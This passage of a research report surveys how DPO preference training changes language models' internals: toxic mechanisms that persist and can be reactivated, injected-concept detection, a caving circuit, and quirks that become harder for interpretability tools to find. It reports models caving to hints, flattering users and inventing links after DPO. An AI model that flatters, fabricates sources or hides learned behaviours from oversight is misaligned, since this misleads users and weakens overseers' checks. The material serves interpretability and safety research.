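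There are reasons to expect DPO to disturb a model less than SFT. The gradient from a pair shrinks as the margin grows, whereas SFT keeps raising the probability of each token in the example answer until it is close to 1. The effects of whatever the two answers share also tend to cancel out. If both are polite and list the same three side effects of a drug, the loss does little to change how the model handles either feature. Typical DPO recipes are also gentler, which may be why DPO stayed at the edge of the rerun band in Chen and colleagues' comparison at equal steps, while SFT went well beyond it.

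But the reference model doesn't prevent both answers from becoming much less likely. The margin is also 5 if the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 4 and the rejected one's falls by 9, and the loss doesn't penalise those falls. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, cite earlier work in which DPO reduced confidence in the desired outputs. They also point out that DPO has the same form as the contrastive losses used to train image models, with a single negative example. Those losses tend to spread a network's representations over more dimensions, so DPO might change a model differently from SFT, not just less.

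### Toxic directions that stayed in place

The best-known mechanistic study of DPO is *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024). In GPT-2 medium, a small and old model, they found directions that the MLPs write into the activations and that make toxic words more likely. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer non-toxic continuations. The model became much less toxic, but the toxic directions remained almost unchanged in its weights. DPO had shifted the activations so that the neurons that write those directions fired less often. When the researchers amplified a few of these neurons, the toxic output came back.

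Gupta and colleagues list this study among several in which fine-tuning strengthened, wrapped or bypassed mechanisms the model already had. It is a useful test case for this report's metrics because the answer is known.

A sufficiency test would have been hard to interpret after DPO, because it would have divided by a score close to zero. Suppose the full model's preference for a toxic word was 4.0 before DPO, and the toxic neurons alone gave 3.0, a sufficiency of 75%. If the two scores after DPO were 0.2 and 0.1, sufficiency would be 50%, but a small change in either score could easily have made it 10% or 200%. A better test would feed the same neurons the activations from before DPO. They should then promote toxic words about as strongly as before, which would show that the mechanism still works and only its input has changed.

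A feature count could have been misleading. A frozen dictionary's entry for a toxic direction would fire less on the new model's activations, and a strict threshold might classify it as dead. Refitting the dictionary might not recover the entry, because an SAE has little to learn from a direction that rarely appears in the activations. Two checks that normally distinguish a stale dictionary from a real loss would then both indicate a loss, even though the weights still held the mechanism. This matters to a developer worried about toxicity because an idle mechanism can be switched on again.

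### Detecting an injected concept before and after DPO

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares SFT and DPO. The researchers built a direction for a concept such as "bread" by taking the model's activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words. They added this direction to the activations in a middle layer and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The score is the share of "yes" answers with an injection minus the share without one, in percentage points, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.

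They ran this test on the public checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B. The base and SFT models often answered "yes" when there was nothing to detect, and the SFT model scored −11.5. The DPO model scored +9.8, with almost no false alarms. The researchers then trained the SFT checkpoint themselves, using LoRA and 5,000 preference pairs, and varied the loss, the labels or β:

| Training from the SFT checkpoint | Score |
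|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers, with a penalty for moving away from the reference | −15.6 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | +5.8 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | +14.4 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | −0.3 |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO, with the two answers swapped at random in about half the pairs | +0.6 |
| DPO, with the two answers swapped in every pair | −21.8 |

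SFT on the preferred answers used the same pairs and training settings as standard DPO, so the objective must account for the difference between them. Chen and colleagues' comparison could not isolate the objective because its DPO runs had a much lower learning rate. The reference model was not essential, and a different loss that also contrasts the two answers scored +14.3. The effect therefore seems to come from the contrast between good and bad answers. DPO applied directly to the base model scored +8.4, so the effect does not depend on doing SFT first.

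Only part of the improvement over the SFT checkpoint is a gain in detection. Even training on random labels raised the score by about 12 points, to roughly 0, which a model can reach just by saying "yes" less often. Only the part of the improvement above 0 shows that the answers carry information about the injection.

The best value of β also depended on the model. The researchers applied DPO to the base version of Gemma3-27B, which had scored −2.7 beforehand. With β at 0.005 the score rose to +4.6, but with β at 0.1, the best setting for OLMo, it fell to −4.9. A developer who tried only one value could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what DPO does.

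These scores measure behaviour. To find the mechanism, the researchers studied the official chat version of Gemma3-27B, which scored +38.2. They used transcoders, relatives of the SAE that approximate what an MLP computes, and found "gate" features that push the model towards answering "no". The most important one fires on text leading up to an emphatic "no". The gates are most active when nothing is injected, and an injection suppresses them. When the researchers reset the top gates to their usual level during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

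The paper describes this circuit as absent from base models, which slightly overstates its evidence. The main gate shows the same pattern in the base model, but much more weakly. The comparison also seems to apply one transcoder to both versions, so the weaker pattern could reflect a poor fit. A test that doesn't use a transcoder avoids this problem. Replacing the layer-45 MLP's output with its average cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2% in the chat model, while no single component mattered in the base model. However, the base model answered "yes" about 40% of the time with or without an injection, so it showed no detection that replacing a component could reduce.

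The gates can't be attributed to DPO either. The researchers' own DPO runs on Gemma did not come close to the official model's score, and they suspect that the official training included other stages or data. The circuit is also only partly interpretable. The gates have clear labels, but hundreds of thousands of earlier features suppress them, and no small group of those features made much difference.

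Removing the direction that controls refusals from the Gemma chat model raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Post-training had apparently left the model with an ability that mostly did not show in its ordinary answers, which resembles the finding of the toxicity study.

### More dimensions after SFT and DPO, fewer after RL

Li and colleagues measured how many dimensions a model's activations effectively use. They took the last layer's activations at the final token of 15,000 web texts and calculated the share of the variance, *p*, along each principal direction. The effective rank is

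effective rank = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

If four directions each hold 25% of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one holds 97% and the other three 1% each, it is about 1.2.

In Tülu 3.1 8B, the effective rank rose steadily during SFT and again during DPO, then fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. There were checkpoints within each stage, so the change of direction is clear. The pattern fits the comparison with contrastive image models, but it comes from one series of models in which DPO followed SFT, so it does not show whether DPO alone would spread out a base model's activations.

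Li and colleagues associate the expansion with a better fit to the training data and less robustness on unfamiliar data. Their evidence for this comes from SFT on checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, so applying the link to DPO is an extrapolation. They describe their findings as mainly correlational.

Effective rank is a poor measure of readability, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean a messier model. Rotating all the activations together could make every entry in a frozen dictionary stop working without changing the effective rank. A rise could mean that the model has gained new features, that old ones have split, or that rare ones have become stronger. A fall can be a bad sign, as in layer 11 of Pythia-160M, where the activations collapsed into a few dimensions and the SAE became useless.

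### A circuit that RL strengthened after DPO

Gupta and colleagues also looked beyond SFT at the circuit behind caving (abandoning a correct answer because of a hint). They compared the DPO checkpoint with the RL checkpoint trained from it. This comparison shows what happens to the circuit after DPO, but not the effect of DPO itself.

Across five sizes of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, a hint raised the probability of the wrong answer more after RL than after DPO in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of these increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model, whose RL stage had changed the weights 45 times less than that of the 8-billion-parameter model.

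To locate the change, Gupta and colleagues ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For hints such as "I think the answer is B", this moved the effect 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. The first control experiment in Tülu failed the rule they had set in advance, because some random sets of layers did as well as the chosen ones. Those sets included a layer with an important head in the circuit. In a second round that excluded such layers, all 20 random sets in each model family moved the effect by less than 30%.

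This is good evidence that a training stage can adjust a circuit without replacing it. A list of the circuit's heads would still be correct after RL, but an estimate of how strongly a hint sways the model would be out of date. Swapping attention patterns between an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained from it would test whether DPO does the same.

### Predicting the effect of DPO from the preference data

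If DPO mainly strengthens or weakens concepts that a model already represents, its effects should be predictable from the preference pairs before training. Bhalla and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, the open dataset used for Olmo 3. They trained the model with SFT and fitted an SAE to layer 24, using chat and web text. They then ran the SAE over the preferred and rejected answers and grouped entries that tended to fire together.

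In the more successful version of the method, they also grouped the preference pairs by subject, without looking at which answer was preferred. For each group of pairs and each group of entries, the prediction is

score = (preferred-minus-rejected difference inside the group of pairs) − (the same difference in all other pairs)

Suppose the entries for refusals lean towards the rejected answer by 0.20 in pairs about medicines and by 0.05 in the other pairs. The score is −0.20 − (−0.05) = −0.15, so DPO should make the model refuse less often when asked about medicines. Subtracting the value for the other pairs matters because preferred answers may be longer overall, and longer answers give every entry more chances to fire.

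Bhalla and colleagues keep a prediction only if it has the same sign in both halves of the data. Goodfire, the company where the study originated, describes the scores in its public viewer for the method as useful for ranking, but warns against treating them as literal significance tests.

They then ran DPO, had the SFT and DPO models answer prompts from Dolci, and compared the entries that fired on the two sets of answers. The predictions explained most of the variation in the observed changes, with an R² of 0.9. A second version, which predicts changes in the answers to a particular type of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. These types of prompt are often rare, at around 0.1% of the data, which probably makes the results noisier.

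Some predictions were useful in practice. The method found many pairs in which the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request. After DPO, the model did worse than its SFT version on standard tests of resistance to harmful requests, and the same happened in three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The second version of the method found that preferred answers to speculative physics questions tended to flatter the user, and that answers on sensitive topics often included links. Both tendencies grew after DPO, and most of the links were invented.

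The R² of 0.9 is impressive, and it suggests that a list of features made before DPO is a good vocabulary for describing much of what DPO does. It doesn't show that the dictionary was still intact after DPO, because the comparison concerns what the models wrote, and answers can change because the model uses a familiar concept more often. The comparison also misses any change that the SAE has no entries for. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the preference pairs, so the agreement could be lower on prompts from other datasets.

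The same study gives a more direct example of an interpretability tool losing its effect. To try to strengthen refusals, Bhalla and colleagues added a refusal direction to the activations on the preferred answers during DPO. After training, adding that direction affected the model's refusals less than before. Recalculating the direction from the trained model recovered only some of the lost effect, so the outdated direction was only part of the problem. They suspect that the model learned to compensate for the added direction because the data trained it to do the opposite. The direction kept more of its effect when they added it on the rejected answers instead. A developer who uses an interpretability tool to steer training should therefore not rely on the same tool alone to check the result.

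### Whether DPO makes a behaviour harder to find

The results so far mostly concern change. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to readability in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained models with about a billion parameters to have a harmless quirk, then measured how well interpretability tools could reveal it. The quirks were believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts.

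They compared seven training methods. Four applied SFT to a finished model, using either chat transcripts or documents about the quirk, with or without unrelated data mixed in. Two applied DPO to a finished model, again with or without unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, reran the DPO stage of OLMo 2's post-training with part of the preference data altered to teach the quirk. They adjusted the training so that all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might find the quirk more easily in some models just because the quirk was stronger in them.

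One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It had to identify the quirk from text that had nothing to do with it:

| How the model learned the quirk | Average success of the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| SFT on answers written by a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
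| SFT on answers written by a model trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| SFT on answers written by a model trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Integrated DPO had the lowest or nearly the lowest score for every quirk, both with the oracle and with a test that amplified the difference in activations between the trained model and its predecessor. Results from a third tool, which translates activations into likely words, did not always match. When the researchers repeated the training for the cake quirk in OLMo with the data in two other orders, the scores barely changed.

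The last row of the table complicates the apparent evidence that DPO makes a model less readable. The models in that row learned the quirk through SFT and were even harder to read than those trained with integrated DPO. The researchers suggest that ordinary quirk training is easy to detect partly because its data is stylistically odd, and that a model trained on another model's natural answers does not pick up that oddness. Among the other training methods, neither SFT nor DPO consistently produced more readable models. The form of the data and its place in the pipeline may therefore matter more than the training objective.

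Mixing in unrelated data was not enough to hide a quirk. In eight comparisons with the oracle on OLMo, mixing clearly lowered the success rate twice, raised it twice and made little difference in the other four.

The main comparison may also put integrated DPO at a disadvantage. The tools compared each model's activations with those of the model it was trained from. For integrated DPO, the difference presumably includes everything else the model learned in the DPO stage, so the quirk is a smaller part of it. Szablewski and colleagues' secondary test, which compares the model with one that went through the same stage without the quirk, isolates the quirk more fairly.

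A low score in these tests could mean that the model learned to show the quirk only where it applies. The oracle looked for traces of the quirk on unrelated text, and a model that makes its cake-baking errors only on cake-baking prompts would leave few traces there. The mechanism might still be perfectly readable on cake-baking prompts. The study does not settle this, and the researchers got little usable signal from SAEs. It does show that a tool's success on a quirk trained in by narrow SFT poorly predicts its success on a behaviour learned during ordinary preference training.

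### Separating DPO from the SFT before it

Most of these results show only what DPO adds to a model already trained with SFT, including the rise in effective rank that Li and colleagues found and Bhalla and colleagues' predictions. The experiments on injected concepts and Chen and colleagues' small runs also applied DPO directly to a base model. Of these two, only the injection experiments matched the training settings of SFT and DPO, and they compared the resulting models by their answers.

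None of these studies tested whether a circuit found in an SFT model is still sufficient after DPO, or counted how many of its features stop firing. The OLMoE paper also does not report whether individual tokens were still routed to the same experts after DPO.

The design of the injection experiments would also suit filling these gaps. A developer would train one copy of an SFT checkpoint with DPO and another with more SFT on the preferred answers, using the same pairs and settings, and repeat both with several seeds. If an old circuit lost sufficiency after DPO but not after the extra SFT, the contrast with rejected answers would be the likely cause. If it lost about as much in both, the cause would more likely be further training on that data. The developer would also have to try several values of β, since the OLMo and Gemma results show that the same value can be too strong for one model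 and about right for another.
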